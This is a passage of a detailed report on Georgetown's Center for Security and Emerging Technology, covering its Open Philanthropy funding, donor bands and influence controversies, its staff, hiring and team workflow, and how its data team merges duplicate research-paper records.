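# How Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology works: its funding, staff, data methods and research focus

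## CSET's founding and its funders

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a policy research organization within Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service in Washington, D.C. It studies how new technologies, especially artificial intelligence (AI), affect national and international security. CSET opened in early 2019 with a $55 million grant from a single philanthropic funder. Its best-known work is on AI talent, China's AI efforts and the supply chain for computer chips.

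About 50 people work at CSET. In an interview that CSET excerpted on its website, executive director Helen Toner described an analysis team, which does most of the research, and separate teams for data, operations and external affairs. They produce reports, briefings for officials, congressional testimony and public data tools. In its annual report for 2025, CSET (2026) described a study of nearly 3,000 AI-related Chinese defense contract awards, an online tool that traces the chip supply chain, essays on biotechnology and bioterrorism, and testimony to a Senate committee on how China acquires foreign technology.

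This work uses two research methods throughout. Bibliometrics measures research activity from publication records, such as how many papers a country's scientists publish on computer vision, who cites them, and who writes with whom. Open-source analysis is intelligence-style research that uses only publicly available documents and data, such as procurement notices, patents and foreign-language journals. The study of Chinese defense contracts is an example of open-source analysis.

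Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and people worry about it for quite different reasons. Misuse is the simplest to picture. The system works as its makers intended, but a person uses it to cause harm, such as by breaking into a hospital's network. Misalignment is the risk that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend, up to loss of human control, even if nobody wants the harm. Competition between states is a separate danger, because governments that fear falling behind may rush untested systems into service or strike first in a crisis. Such a race can make misalignment more likely, since a hurried developer has less time to look for it, but a researcher can study the race for a whole career without working on misalignment.

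### The 2019 grant and the reasons for it

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, provided CSET's founding money. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, launched the grantmaker, and their fortune has supplied most of the $7 billion it has given away, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. In January 2019 it recommended a grant to Georgetown of $55 million over five years, under its program on potential risks from advanced AI. Muehlhauser announced the grant for the funder on February 28 in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank* (2019).

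Georgetown University billed the center as the largest in the United States for AI and policy. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had run IARPA, the research agency of the U.S. intelligence community. Matheny said the center was starting with AI because the demand for policy analysis on it "has grown much faster than the supply."

*Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* explains why Open Philanthropy funded CSET. Open Philanthropy reasoned that if AI research kept moving quickly, governments would face more frequent calls to act, and a large funding decision or a new regulation could greatly change both the benefits and the risks. In 2019 it was hard to foresee which details would matter, so the funder chose to pay for a standing source of good advice, which it considered one of the most promising ways to reduce the risks over the long run.

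The rest of Open Philanthropy's case was that the national security and foreign policy circles CSET would advise cared too much about technological superiority. It took this view from *Technology Roulette*, a report that former Navy secretary Richard Danzig wrote for the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank. Open Philanthropy had paid for outreach about that report. On this argument, a technological lead does not ensure safety, because it does nothing to prevent accidents or address what Danzig called emergent effects, which are properties of a whole system that nobody could find by inspecting any one part. Danzig's example was the First World War, which he saw as a consequence of how states had adapted to new technology. For AI, Open Philanthropy had in mind arms-race dynamics and "use it or lose it" first strikes, in which a state attacks early because it expects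 to lose its weapons if it waits.

Open Philanthropy thought that some of the most important risks from advanced AI were accidents and emergent effects, and that a single-minded pursuit of superiority could make them much worse. Misalignment would fall under accidents, though the word does not appear on the grant page, and arms races fall under emergent effects. Studying rivalry between the United States and China would therefore have been well within the grant's terms, at least if CSET also warned against racing.

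The center's stated goals included assessing technology developments around the world, particularly in countries of interest to American policymakers, writing reports and briefings with practical policy options, and preparing staff and students for key roles in the policy community. None mentioned technical work on making AI systems safe. Any claim that CSET drifted from its founding purpose has to account for how broadly this document defined that purpose from the start.

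Open Philanthropy also published its doubts about the grant. It worried that advice might come too early to be useful, because the risks of advanced AI were still speculative and poorly understood, and that drawing Washington's attention to AI might bring on harmful regulation before anyone knew how to regulate well. It also noted that new organizations generally run into unexpected trouble. Its most specific reservation was that it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left, because his leadership "contributes substantially" to the case for the grant. It still judged the grant an excellent bet by its "hits-based" standard, under which a funder accepts many failures for the sake of a few large successes.

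### Later grants and later directors

Matheny left after about two years. He held several senior posts in the Biden White House between March 2021 and June 2022, and he now runs the RAND Corporation, a large research institute with long ties to the Defense Department. Open Philanthropy's funding grew after he left. It had recommended $8 million for general support in January 2021, shortly before his departure. In August 2021, it recommended $38.92 million over three years, again for general support and particularly for work on security and AI. Open Philanthropy's biosecurity program also made a separate $3.33 million grant for a project on dual-use bioscience research, which could serve both medicine and weapons.

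| Open Philanthropy grant | Amount | Term | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | $55.00 million | five years | launching CSET |
| January 2021 | $8.00 million | not stated | general support |
| August 2021 | $38.92 million | three years | general support, particularly security and AI |
| Biosecurity grant, following the August 2021 award | $3.33 million | three years | dual-use research in the biosciences |
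| Total | $105.25 million | | |

In August 2021, CSET announced that Open Philanthropy had increased its grant by $42 million, bringing total funding for 2019 to 2025 to more than $100 million. No single grant in the table is for $42 million, but the last two add up to $42.25 million, so CSET most likely counted them together. All the grants add up to $105.25 million, which is consistent with CSET's total. Some press reports give a figure of $97 million, which equals $55 million plus $42 million and seems to leave out the $8 million grant.

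General support does not commit the recipient to a list of reports. Dewey Murdick, who joined CSET as its first director of data science and had become its director by August 2021, called this model unique among think tanks because it let researchers pursue the most important topics without being tied to short-term project deliverables. A funder that gives general support has little control over any particular study but more influence over who leads the organization. Open Philanthropy had said it chose CSET partly for its leader at the time, Matheny. It described him as unusually attentive to risks from emerging technologies and said he broadly shared its interest in cost-effective ways of doing good.

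Murdick stayed until September 2, 2025, when CSET appointed Helen Toner interim executive director. Like both of her predecessors, Toner had been on the founding team, and she had worked at Open Philanthropy before that. CSET still called her interim executive director when she testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee on April 22, 2026, but Georgetown University's profile page, *Helen Toner*, now lists her as executive director.

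### Who pays now

CSET depends on money from outside the university, and the 2021 grants were supposed to fund it through 2025. Grants from other foundations since 2023 have been far smaller. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* grant page lists $300,000 over 24 months from December 2023, and a second Hewlett grant of $275,000 over 12 months followed in October 2024. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Georgetown University* grant provided CSET with $250,000 for work between November 2023 and February 2025 on how the federal government might use generative AI.

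CSET's *Funding Policy* lists all of the center's donors in bands by the amount they gave. Open Philanthropy, still listed under its old name, is the only donor in the top band.

| Band | Donors |
|---|---|
| $10 million or more | Open Philanthropy |
| $1 million to $9,999,999 | Google.org, Hewlett Foundation, Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, Musk Foundation, NobleReach Foundation, Craig Falls |
| $500,000 to $999,999 | The Diller – von Furstenberg Foundation |
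| $200,000 to $499,999 | Frontier Model Forum AI Safety Fund, Rockefeller Foundation, Smith Richardson Foundation, Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, Effective Giving, Rob Granieri Fund |
| $15,000 to $199,999 | Microsoft, Apple, Google Research, Scale AI, Leidos, Schmidt Sciences, Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, National Science Foundation, the Chao family, one anonymous donor |
| $2,500 to $14,999 | Domino Data Lab, Forterra, Nvidia, Richard Danzig, Timothy McDonald, one anonymous donor |

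The bands make it hard to see how lopsided the funding has been, but they allow a rough estimate. The gifts from donors below Open Philanthropy would total about $8 million if each gave the least its band allows, and about $66 million if each gave the most. Open Philanthropy's known grants total $105 million, so its share of the listed money is between about 61 and 93 percent.

Several donors have a commercial stake in what CSET studies. Google's philanthropic arm has given at least $1 million. Microsoft, Apple and the data-labeling company Scale AI have each given less than $200,000. The chip designer Nvidia, whose sales to China depend on the export rules that CSET analyzes, has given less than $15,000. The AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI and Anthropic, is also listed as a donor, though neither company is listed by name. Companies can also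 join CSET Forum, a membership program for firms, foundations and individuals with "a stake in security and tech research."

On the list of gifts made in 2025, by contrast, Craig Falls and Google.org are in the top band, at $1 million or more each. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, is in the next band, along with the NobleReach, Smith Richardson and Hewlett foundations. Neither Open Philanthropy nor Coefficient Giving is listed. That does not necessarily mean a break, because a multi-year grant from an earlier year would not appear as a 2025 gift, and CSET may still have had such money to spend. The funder was not short of money either. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) put its total giving for 2025 at more than $1 billion. Still, the gifts on the 2025 list total at least about $2.4 million (the top band is open-ended, so a maximum can't be calculated),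 while the founding grant alone averaged $11 million a year. If the founding funder has stepped back, CSET now depends more on companies and individual donors than ever before.

### The charge of hidden influence

Open Philanthropy's grants drew little public attention until October 2023, when Brendan Bordelon of Politico published an investigation of its reach in Washington. Lazzaro (2023) summarized the findings in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer's three lieutenants on AI legislation each had one of these fellows on staff. Critics feared that the network's focus on long-term risks would distract Congress from rules that would restrain technology companies sooner. They also pointed to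 Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic.

This account placed effective altruism behind the network. The movement tries to use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members rank an AI catastrophe among the most serious threats to humanity. The researcher Deborah Raji added an economic objection, which The New American repeated. She argued that a licensing system for AI would favor the few large firms able to comply with it, and that those were the firms in Open Philanthropy's circle.

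The fellowships at the center of the story belonged to the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a separate nonprofit linked to CSET through its staff. In *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, the Washington Examiner reported that Horizon's co-founder and its senior director for programs had both worked at CSET, and that Open Philanthropy gave Horizon $2.9 million in seed money.

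Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, answered that the program served no particular policy goals, did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks, and included fellows with diverse views on them, TYT (2023) reported. Mike Levine, speaking for Open Philanthropy, said that Horizon was a separate organization whose founders had consulted for the funder only until they could set up their own legal entity. Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department, told VentureBeat that Pentagon staff had worked on AI long before effective altruists arrived in Washington, and that anyone who thought officials were "somehow being duped" was wrong.

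The charge has since recurred in politics. In July 2024 Senator Ted Cruz cited the Politico story in a letter to the National Science Foundation (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He asked which of the agency's staff had come in under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a 1970 law that lets universities and nonprofits lend employees to the government. The letter mentions Moskovitz and effective altruism but not CSET. In November 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, blamed public distrust of the technology on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex," Fortune (2025) reported. Coefficient Giving's chief executive has conceded that the name "effective altruism" carries "a lot of baggage," according to The Next Web.

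Two critics have targeted CSET directly. From the left, Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) argued that the Biden administration's October 2022 limits on chip exports gave every sign of having come from CSET. Its evidence was that senior White House figures with CSET ties had earlier written and spoken about using export rules to slow China's progress in AI. That is good evidence of shared opinions and personnel, but weaker evidence that the center, let alone its funder, directed the policy.

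The right-leaning Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) draws on government records. They show that Matheny, once he was in the White House, used the same 1970 law to bring in Ben Buchanan, who ran CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity. Buchanan later helped design the chip controls. Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021, and Anthropic later lobbied to keep such controls.

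The same records weaken the charge in one respect, because they show that the federal government reimbursed Georgetown every month for the salary it kept paying Buchanan, so no donor bore the cost. The newspaper also acknowledged that ties to CSET do not prove that donors dictated anyone's views, since donors often back people who already agree with them. Buchanan replied that he had broken no law or ethics rule and had reported only to Biden and senior White House officials. In 2025 Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

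These accusations are in some tension. Politico said Open Philanthropy's money pushed Washington to focus on speculative dangers from AI itself, while Jacobin said it pushed Washington toward economic conflict with China, which is close to the fixation on superiority that the funder had warned against in 2019. Both could be true of different grantees, but Jacobin's account is much closer to the work CSET is known for. Lazzaro's word for how the wider network operated, "covertly," also fits CSET badly, because preparing people for government posts was a published goal of the founding grant, and in 2021 CSET advertised that former staff were working at the National Security Council and in Congress.

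CSET's formal safeguards deal mainly with its employees, who must disclose outside obligations, relationships and financial interests that might overlap with their work. Managers keep these disclosures in an internal register and review them twice a year and whenever a new project begins. If they find a conflict, they can add a disclosure to the report or take the person off the project. Georgetown's policy on financial conflicts also applies. CSET describes itself as nonpartisan, says it does not lobby for specific actions, and says its research agenda comes from policymakers' questions and its staff's judgment.

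Outsiders cannot inspect the register. None of these rules addresses the most plausible way for a funder to shape a research center, which is to decide whether it exists and who runs it. The published grant page is more informative about that than the conflict-of-interest policy. Open Philanthropy picked a director whose concerns it shared, gave him $55 million, and let him and the people he hired choose the studies.

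## The people CSET hires and how its teams work together

Most of the people Jason Matheny chose to start CSET had worked in government or studied it, and few had built an AI system. On its page about the 2019 grant, Open Philanthropy named seven of them and praised their ability to give "safety-conscious advice." Their careers closely match CSET's later research, since the team included specialists in data analysis, Chinese science, cyber conflict and AI policy from the start.

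### The founding team

Dewey Murdick, CSET's first director of data science, brought the method that sets it apart from most think tanks. Analysts try to find out how many scientists a rival country has put on a problem, how much it is spending, and whether the work is moving from theory toward application, and then project the trend forward. Murdick, who has a doctorate in engineering physics, told Schneider in *CSET*, a 2022 interview for the newsletter ChinaTalk, that he began this kind of analysis in late 2004. It was so new then that officials asked how it could help them.

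Murdick had done such work inside government. He co-founded an "anticipatory intelligence" office at IARPA, Matheny's former agency, according to *Dr. Dewey Murdick*, a profile by the Center for a New American Security. He was also chief analytics officer at the Department of Homeland Security, and later ran science analytics at the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropy of Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan.

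William Hannas came from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), where he was the main analyst of Chinese science and technology at the Open Source Enterprise, the unit that works from public material. He had also monitored Asian-language publications for the government's older Foreign Broadcast Information Service and taught Chinese and Korean at Georgetown. He became lead analyst at CSET and still holds that post.

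Helen Toner had advised policymakers and grantmakers on AI at Open Philanthropy, then spent nine months in Beijing studying China's AI industry for an Oxford research center. She was also a lead co-author of *The Malicious Use of AI*, a report on how criminals and states might abuse the technology. These details come from LittleSis' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology and Georgetown University*, an entry in a public database of organizations and their ties that reproduces CSET's early staff biographies.

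Two founders specialized in cyber policy. Ben Buchanan taught at Georgetown and had written *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, a book on hacking and relations between states. Michael Sulmeyer had worked on arms control at the Pentagon, and later directed plans and operations for cyber policy in the Office of the Secretary of Defense before running a cybersecurity project at Harvard. The other two were Jamie Baker, a former chief judge of the appeals court for the armed forces, and Tessa Baker, who ran operations and had surveyed business leaders for the research firm Gartner.

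Of the seven, only Murdick had led machine-learning research, and he did it to analyze science. None had a background in technical AI safety. This gives some support to the idea that staffing drew CSET toward China and away from misalignment risk. But CSET's focus could easily have determined its staffing instead, because its goals already included assessing technology in countries of interest to Washington, and Matheny would naturally have recruited people who could do that.

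The next hires had similar backgrounds. By about 2020, CSET's distinguished fellows included Sue Gordon and Stephanie O'Sullivan, who had each been the second-ranking official in U.S. intelligence, and Robert Cardillo, who had run the agency that analyzes satellite imagery. Igor Mikolic-Torreira, the first director of analysis, had a doctorate in mathematics and had deployed with aircraft carrier groups as an operations analyst. Zachary Arnold had practiced project finance law. Huey-Meei Chang had a degree in mathematical statistics and had taught Chinese and document analysis to diplomats, defense staff and intelligence officers for 12 years.

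CSET had looser links to people closer to AI development. Jack Clark, then the policy director of OpenAI, was a non-resident fellow, meaning he contributed from outside while keeping his main job. Tim Rudner, whose research covered machine learning and AI safety, was also a non-resident fellow in January 2022.

### How many people work there

CSET started with two people in 2019 and grew quickly. *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode from that July (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), put its size at 30. In its fifth-anniversary report, CSET (2023) counted 63 full-time staff, 37 Georgetown student interns, eight visiting fellows and a few part-time employees, affiliates and outside interns. It also reported 41 "new colleagues" that year, of whom only ten were full-time employees and 23 were student assistants.

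The full-time staff has since shrunk by about a fifth. CSET's *Our Team* page listed 56 people in July 2026, or 49 without the seven non-resident fellows and other affiliates. The large 2021 grants were nearing the end of their term, which may explain the decline, though slow replacement of people who left would have the same effect.

By job title, about 23 of those 49 people work in analysis, 13 on the data team, and 13 in management, operations and communications. In 2022 Schneider counted nine people on the data team and more than 30 analysts. Even allowing for differences in who counts as an analyst, the ratio of data specialists to analysts has risen, from roughly one for every three or four in 2022 to more than one for every two now.

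A later list on CSET's *Data* page has 12 people. Catherine Aiken directs the team and Ronnie Kinoshita is her deputy. The other ten are four data research analysts (one senior), two data scientists, two software engineers, a machine-learning engineer and the translation manager. The July list also included a survey researcher.

CSET's analysis staff is mostly senior. In July 2026 it had three senior fellows, seven research fellows and eight senior research analysts, but only one research analyst. CSET was recruiting several more that summer.

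### What each job requires

Research analyst is the junior policy post. In the advertisement that closed in July 2026, CSET asked for a bachelor's degree and two years of experience in research and policy analysis. The work includes reviewing literature, interviewing experts, building and analyzing datasets, and writing reports with more senior colleagues. Applicants had to be comfortable with spreadsheets and know at least one statistical language or program, such as Python, R or Stata. CSET preferred applicants with a master's degree, coursework in statistics, and some knowledge of SQL, the standard language for querying databases.

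CSET advertised the research analyst job at $72,000 to $80,000. Georgetown posted the same job on a commercial site with slightly different terms. *Research Analyst, Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET)* required at least three years of experience and listed the position's full pay band, $54,616 to $100,493. CSET's narrower range is a better guide to what a new analyst will earn.

Data research analysts do the quantitative work on policy projects but belong to the data team. CSET described the post as a "bridge between the data and analysis teams" when it last advertised it, in 2025. It wanted three to five years of work experience, including two of quantitative analysis and one with SQL, Python and data visualization, though coursework could count toward those. This is the only post in the table below for which CSET required samples of both code and writing.

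Data scientists build the systems that other staff depend on. In June 2026 CSET advertised for a data scientist to load large datasets, maintain the automated steps that clean and update them, and use techniques such as classification and clustering to make them useful for research. The person hired would also help improve the Map of Science, CSET's public tool for exploring research. Candidates who passed a phone interview had to complete a coding exercise at home.

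The team's engineers turn this material into public websites. A user experience (UX) engineer designs and builds the parts of a site that visitors see, which includes interviewing users, testing whether people with disabilities can use the site, and writing the code. CSET required applicants for this job to have a design portfolio and seven years of experience, counting any coursework and internships. They also had to complete a take-home exercise.

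Two CSET jobs, survey researcher and translation manager, have little equivalent at an ordinary think tank. The survey researcher designs questionnaires, decides whom to sample, and handles approval by the Institutional Review Board, the university committee that checks the ethics of research on people. CSET last advertised that job in 2024, so the advertised pay may be out of date. The translation manager, Ben Murphy, commissions and oversees translations, mostly from Chinese, and writes and reviews research.

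Fellows lead the research. CSET's clearest recent description of what it requires of them is its *Frontier AI Research Lead* advertisement, for a research fellow or senior fellow to start a frontier AI team. Both grades require a graduate degree. A research fellow also needs three years of experience in research and policy analysis, while a senior fellow needs five years in senior public service or ten years of increasingly responsible work in the private sector. Applicants send two writing samples and explain why a recent development in advanced AI matters for policy.

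| Post and deadline | Minimum degree and experience | Skills and tests | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research analyst, July 2026 | Bachelor's; 2 years | Spreadsheets, one statistical language; writing sample | $72,000–$80,000 |
| Data research analyst, September 2025 | Bachelor's; 3–5 years | SQL, Python, visualization; writing and coding samples | $75,000–$90,000 |
| Data scientist, June 2026 | Bachelor's in a quantitative field; 2 years | SQL, Python, cloud computing; code sample and take-home exercise | $120,000–$145,000 |
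| UX engineer, May 2026 | Bachelor's; 7 years | JavaScript, HTML, CSS; portfolio and take-home exercise | $115,000–$135,000 |
| Survey researcher, September 2024 | Bachelor's; 2 years each of quantitative analysis and research | Survey design and distribution; writing sample | $85,000–$100,000 |
| Research fellow, rolling (open in autumn 2026) | Graduate degree; 3 years | Research, briefing, management; two writing samples | $100,000–$130,000 |
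| Senior fellow, rolling (open in autumn 2026) | Graduate degree; 5 years in senior public service or 10 in the private sector | As above, plus experience mentoring staff | $160,000–$190,000 |

At CSET, a data scientist with a bachelor's degree and two years of experience starts at $120,000. That is 50% more than the best-paid new research analyst with the same minimum qualifications, and more than many research fellows with graduate degrees. A think tank that wants a data team has to accept this gap or hope that programmers will take a large pay cut to work on policy. Schneider estimated that some CSET reports cost more than $750,000, compared with the $100,000 to $200,000 he considered normal for policy research. Part of that money paid for commercial data, but salaries like these must account for much of the rest.

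CSET does not pay relocation costs, and none of the posts in the table is open to anyone who needs Georgetown to sponsor a work visa. The visa rule excludes many foreign graduates of American universities, including some with the technical or Chinese-language skills that CSET values. The rule is awkward for a center that has published recommendations on skilled immigration, although the university, rather than CSET, may well have set these terms.

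### Skills common to every post, and the place of machine learning

CSET asks everyone in these posts to communicate well, work with people from other fields, and keep up with national security policy. Even the UX engineer's duties include following developments in AI and biotechnology. Policy staff must also handle data. Fellows need some familiarity with interpreting and visualizing it, and research analysts must be able to do basic statistical work.

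Murdick thought other technical organizations lacked this mixture. He told Schneider that he had worked in places with gifted scientists who had no sense of what policymakers could decide. His favorite counterexample was Saif Khan, a patent attorney who taught himself the chip industry over several years at CSET and could explain it in terms officials could use. Murdick said CSET tried to hire people who respected their colleagues' time and views, so that staff would feel safe trying things that might fail.

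None of these advertisements requires Chinese. The closest is the one for a data scientist, which lists experience with data in several languages as one of five optional advantages. CSET relies instead on a few specialists, such as Hannas, Chang and Murphy, whose work its other analysts can use. In ChinaTalk's December 2025 interview *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*, Toner described China specialists "woven throughout our team," some with language skills and others with subject knowledge.

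None of the seven posts requires machine-learning research experience either. For the data scientist, experience using machine learning or language models to process data is only an advantage. The frontier AI lead must know the field deeply and be comfortable interpreting technical papers, but needs only one of four kinds of expertise: hands-on work developing, training, deploying or evaluating large models; computing requirements; Chinese AI; or the debates over safety and governance, including loss of control.

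Some CSET staff have technical experience in AI. Research fellow Colin Shea-Blymyer won a contest in attacking generative AI systems at DEF CON, a large hacking convention, according to CSET's *2024 Annual Report* (2025). Data team members Rebecca Gelles and Ronnie Kinoshita presented a paper at one of the main academic AI conferences the same year. Jennifer Melot, a former senior software engineer at CSET, joined from an AI group at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defense research center. CSET also pays outside researchers to do technical work through its Foundational Research Grants program.

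These hiring terms would limit some kinds of research much more than others. To train models and test whether they deceive their developers, CSET would need several people with laboratory experience, which it does not recruit for. But its current staff could study misalignment as a policy problem by interviewing experts, comparing companies' safety plans or counting papers on the subject. A shortage of machine-learning researchers therefore cannot by itself explain a shortage of reports on misalignment.

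Beliefs may matter more than skills here. Toner told ChinaTalk that she came from the AI safety community but that most of her team was not "AGI-pilled," meaning convinced that AI will soon match people at nearly everything. Analysts who doubt such systems are near have less reason to propose studies of how people might lose control of them. Toner said she hoped to increase CSET's work on frontier AI and was already hiring for it. CSET was still advertising for the lead in autumn 2026, which suggests people with the right mix of knowledge are hard to find, or at least hard to attract on a think tank salary.

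### How a project moves between teams

CSET has a matrix structure, in which each employee belongs to a permanent team but works on projects with people from other teams. Research analysts report to the lead of their research area, such as cybersecurity and AI, who reports to the director of analysis, Cara LaPointe. Data scientists, engineers and the survey researcher report to Aiken, while data research analysts report to Kinoshita.

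CSET's job advertisements describe most of the steps in a project. A fellow or research lead usually starts one by developing a proposal, alone or with analysts, data scientists and the center's leaders. The September 2026 advertisement for a *National Security Applications of AI Research Lead* makes the lead responsible for guiding each project through a set process "from ideation and initiation to publication and engagement." The lead also has to keep the team's projects in line with the center's priorities, which limits fellows' choice of topics.

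If the project needs data, its leader then works out a research plan with the data team. They identify the data they need, estimate how much of the data team's time the project will take, and consider what could go wrong. The data team maintains nearly 60 datasets ready for analysis, so they often start by checking whether one of them can answer the question. If the project needs a survey, the survey researcher judges whether it is feasible and takes it through ethics review.

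From this point, a data research analyst usually connects the two sides. CSET assigns each one to a line of research, such as workforce or military applications, and expects them to manage and prioritize the data team's work on it. They prepare the data, choose suitable methods and interpret the results. Data scientists handle larger technical problems, such as building a new dataset or training a model to sort documents. Research analysts read the literature, conduct interviews and do simpler data tasks with the data team's guidance. Murphy's translation service provides foreign-language documents when a project needs them.

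CSET reviews the numbers and the argument separately. Data research analysts check one another's code and analysis, while fellows edit other researchers' drafts for rigor, tone and consistency with earlier CSET work. Murphy also reviews work on China. These reviewers are all colleagues, who can catch a coding error or a bad translation but are less likely to catch an assumption that everyone at CSET shares.

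Researchers at every grade work on the briefings that follow publication. Junior analysts help prepare them, and fellows deliver them to officials. In 2023 CSET claimed more than 600 "engagements with decision-makers," but about half were media interviews or quotes. It also gave more than 300 briefings and testified eight times. Toner told ChinaTalk that CSET had always sought out the relevant officials and worked with their staff on legislation. She also said that former intelligence officers on the team dreaded promoting themselves on social media.

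CSET's teams work together on both articles and tools. Hanna Dohmen, a senior research analyst, and Jacob Feldgoise, a senior data research analyst, belong to different teams and have different managers, but they wrote a September 2026 article on China's chipmaking equipment together. The workforce and data teams jointly built PATHWISE, a public tool that shows where in the United States colleges train cyber and AI workers and where employers want them.

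The main advantage of a separate data team is that its work outlasts any one project. The team can reuse a dataset it built for a study of military contracts in the next study, and specialists can check methods across the whole center. The drawback is that everyone competes for the same dozen people. A data research analyst also has to satisfy both a manager and the fellow who supervises and coaches the analyst on a project. If the data team is short of time, CSET's leaders have to decide which research area waits, and a proposal that can use an existing dataset has an obvious advantage over one that needs new data.

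Research leads now have to help raise money. The national security lead works on proposals and joins meetings with current and prospective funders, and research analysts also support grant applications. In 2022 Murdick told Schneider that CSET took no money from governments or corporations, and that a "firewall" kept its main funder, Open Philanthropy, from exercising editorial control or reviewing hires. CSET has since accepted both corporate and government money. Researchers who have to win grants will inevitably think about what funders will pay for, even though meeting with funders does not give those funders control over reports.

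### Into government and out again

One of CSET's founding goals was to prepare people for government, and it uses that goal to recruit. It promises fellows exposure to public service careers and describes their jobs as part of training "the next generation of decision-makers." This preparation starts with students. In autumn 2026 CSET was offering Georgetown master's students research posts on how soldiers work with autonomous systems, on mapping science, and on classifying more than 14,000 pieces of space debris. At least two of its early research analysts, Dakota Cary and Husanjot Chahal, came through Georgetown's security studies program.

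Matheny and Buchanan, who both went to the Biden White House, are the best-known alumni. Another, Emily Weinstein, went to the Commerce Department. As a research fellow she studied technology competition with China, and in February 2023 she moderated a public discussion with Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo about the law that subsidizes American chip factories. CSET's *Emily S. Weinstein* page now lists her as an alumna whose final title was Commerce Department Fellow. That title suggests she kept a formal position at Georgetown while working for the department, as Buchanan did at the White House.

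Movement from government to CSET is at least as important to the center. Anna Puglisi, who directed its biotechnology program in 2022, had been the national counterintelligence officer for East Asia. John Bansemer joined the cyber team after retiring from the Air Force as a lieutenant general. Sulmeyer, one of the seven founders, is now a faculty affiliate. People like these know which official will make a decision and what information would help. CSET also has public service fellows, according to its *Who We Are* page.

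Such careers make it harder to distinguish independent advisers from officials. An analyst who hopes to work at the Commerce Department has some incentive to study questions the department already cares about and to avoid conclusions that would hurt their chances of being hired. No published figures show how many CSET employees go into government, so the strength of this incentive is hard to tell. The incentive would favor subjects such as chips and military AI, for which agencies have budgets and staff, over misalignment, for which they had very few jobs in CSET's early years.

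The center's success in placing people also means that it loses staff. Of the seven founders whom Open Philanthropy named, only Toner and Hannas were still on the full-time staff in July 2026. In December 2024 four people published a paper on CSET's methods for identifying research on emerging technologies. By July 2026 Aiken was the only one of the four still on the staff list. The written methods and code remain, but a successor has to learn the reasons for each choice. When a policy analyst leaves, the center loses relationships with officials that took years to build.

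CSET has limited the damage partly by promoting from within. Aiken arrived as a survey specialist and now directs the data team. Olivia Albrighton-Vanway started as an operations analyst and now runs operations, and Toner was the first director of strategy. The data team has also kept an early data scientist, Daniel Chou. But turnover among senior staff has been heavy. LaPointe joined as director of analysis in autumn 2025, soon after Toner took over, and CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes a strategic review during the transition. In autumn 2026 the center needed new leads for frontier AI and national security and was seeking a part-time recruiter to help find them.

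CSET also faces more competition for staff, because analysts who can work with both data and policy have more potential employers than in 2019. Toner told ChinaTalk that other think tanks had adopted parts of CSET's model, which she took as proof that the approach works. She named RAND, which has built a much larger program on technology and security, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, which now does more translation and data visualization.

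## Counting and mapping the world's research papers

CSET counts and maps research papers using its Merged Academic Corpus, a private database with records of more than 280 million articles. These include journal papers, conference papers and preprints, which researchers post online without waiting for peer review. CSET's data team compiles the corpus from several other databases and uses models to sort the papers by subject. The team publishes many of the results through the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), CSET's public website of data tools and datasets.

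### Building the merged corpus

CSET has replaced most of its sources since 2023. *Identifying AI Research* (Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham, 2023) listed six in July of that year. Two were the commercial databases Web of Science and Dimensions. The others were Microsoft Academic Graph, an index that had shut down in 2021; China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), the main database of Chinese-language academic writing; arXiv, a preprint website popular with AI researchers; and Papers With Code, a free collection of machine-learning papers.

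*Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* (Aiken, Dunham and colleagues, 2024) reports that by December 2024 CSET had replaced Dimensions, Microsoft Academic Graph and CNKI with OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar and The Lens. ETO's *Documentation* for the corpus no longer lists Web of Science either. CSET lost access to CNKI, as did many other organizations outside China. CSET's figures from 2022 and 2026 therefore come from quite different collections of papers.

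The same paper often appears in several databases, so CSET's software has to find the duplicates. It first strips accents, punctuation, numbers and spaces from titles and abstracts. It also sets aside any title, abstract or DOI (a permanent code that identifies a publication) that occurs more than 10 times, because a title like "Editorial" would join many unrelated records. It then treats two records as one paper if they meet any of these conditions:

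- They match on at least two of these four fields: title, abstract, DOI and list of references.
- They match on one of those fields and also on either the year or the authors' last names.
- Their titles and abstracts are nearly identical as text, and the year is the same.

Suppose two researchers post a preprint and publish a revised version in a journal a year later. The software would merge the two invented records below, even though they don't share an abstract or a reference list, because both titles become "RobotGraspingASurvey" after cleaning and the authors' last names match.

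| Field | Preprint | Journal version | Merged record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | Robot Grasping: A Survey | Robot Grasping – A Survey | Robot Grasping – A Survey |
| Abstract | Original | Rewritten | Rewritten |
| DOI | None | Journal's DOI | Journal's DOI |
| Authors | Li, Ortega | Li, Ortega | Li, Ortega |
| Year | 2021 | 2022 | 2021 |
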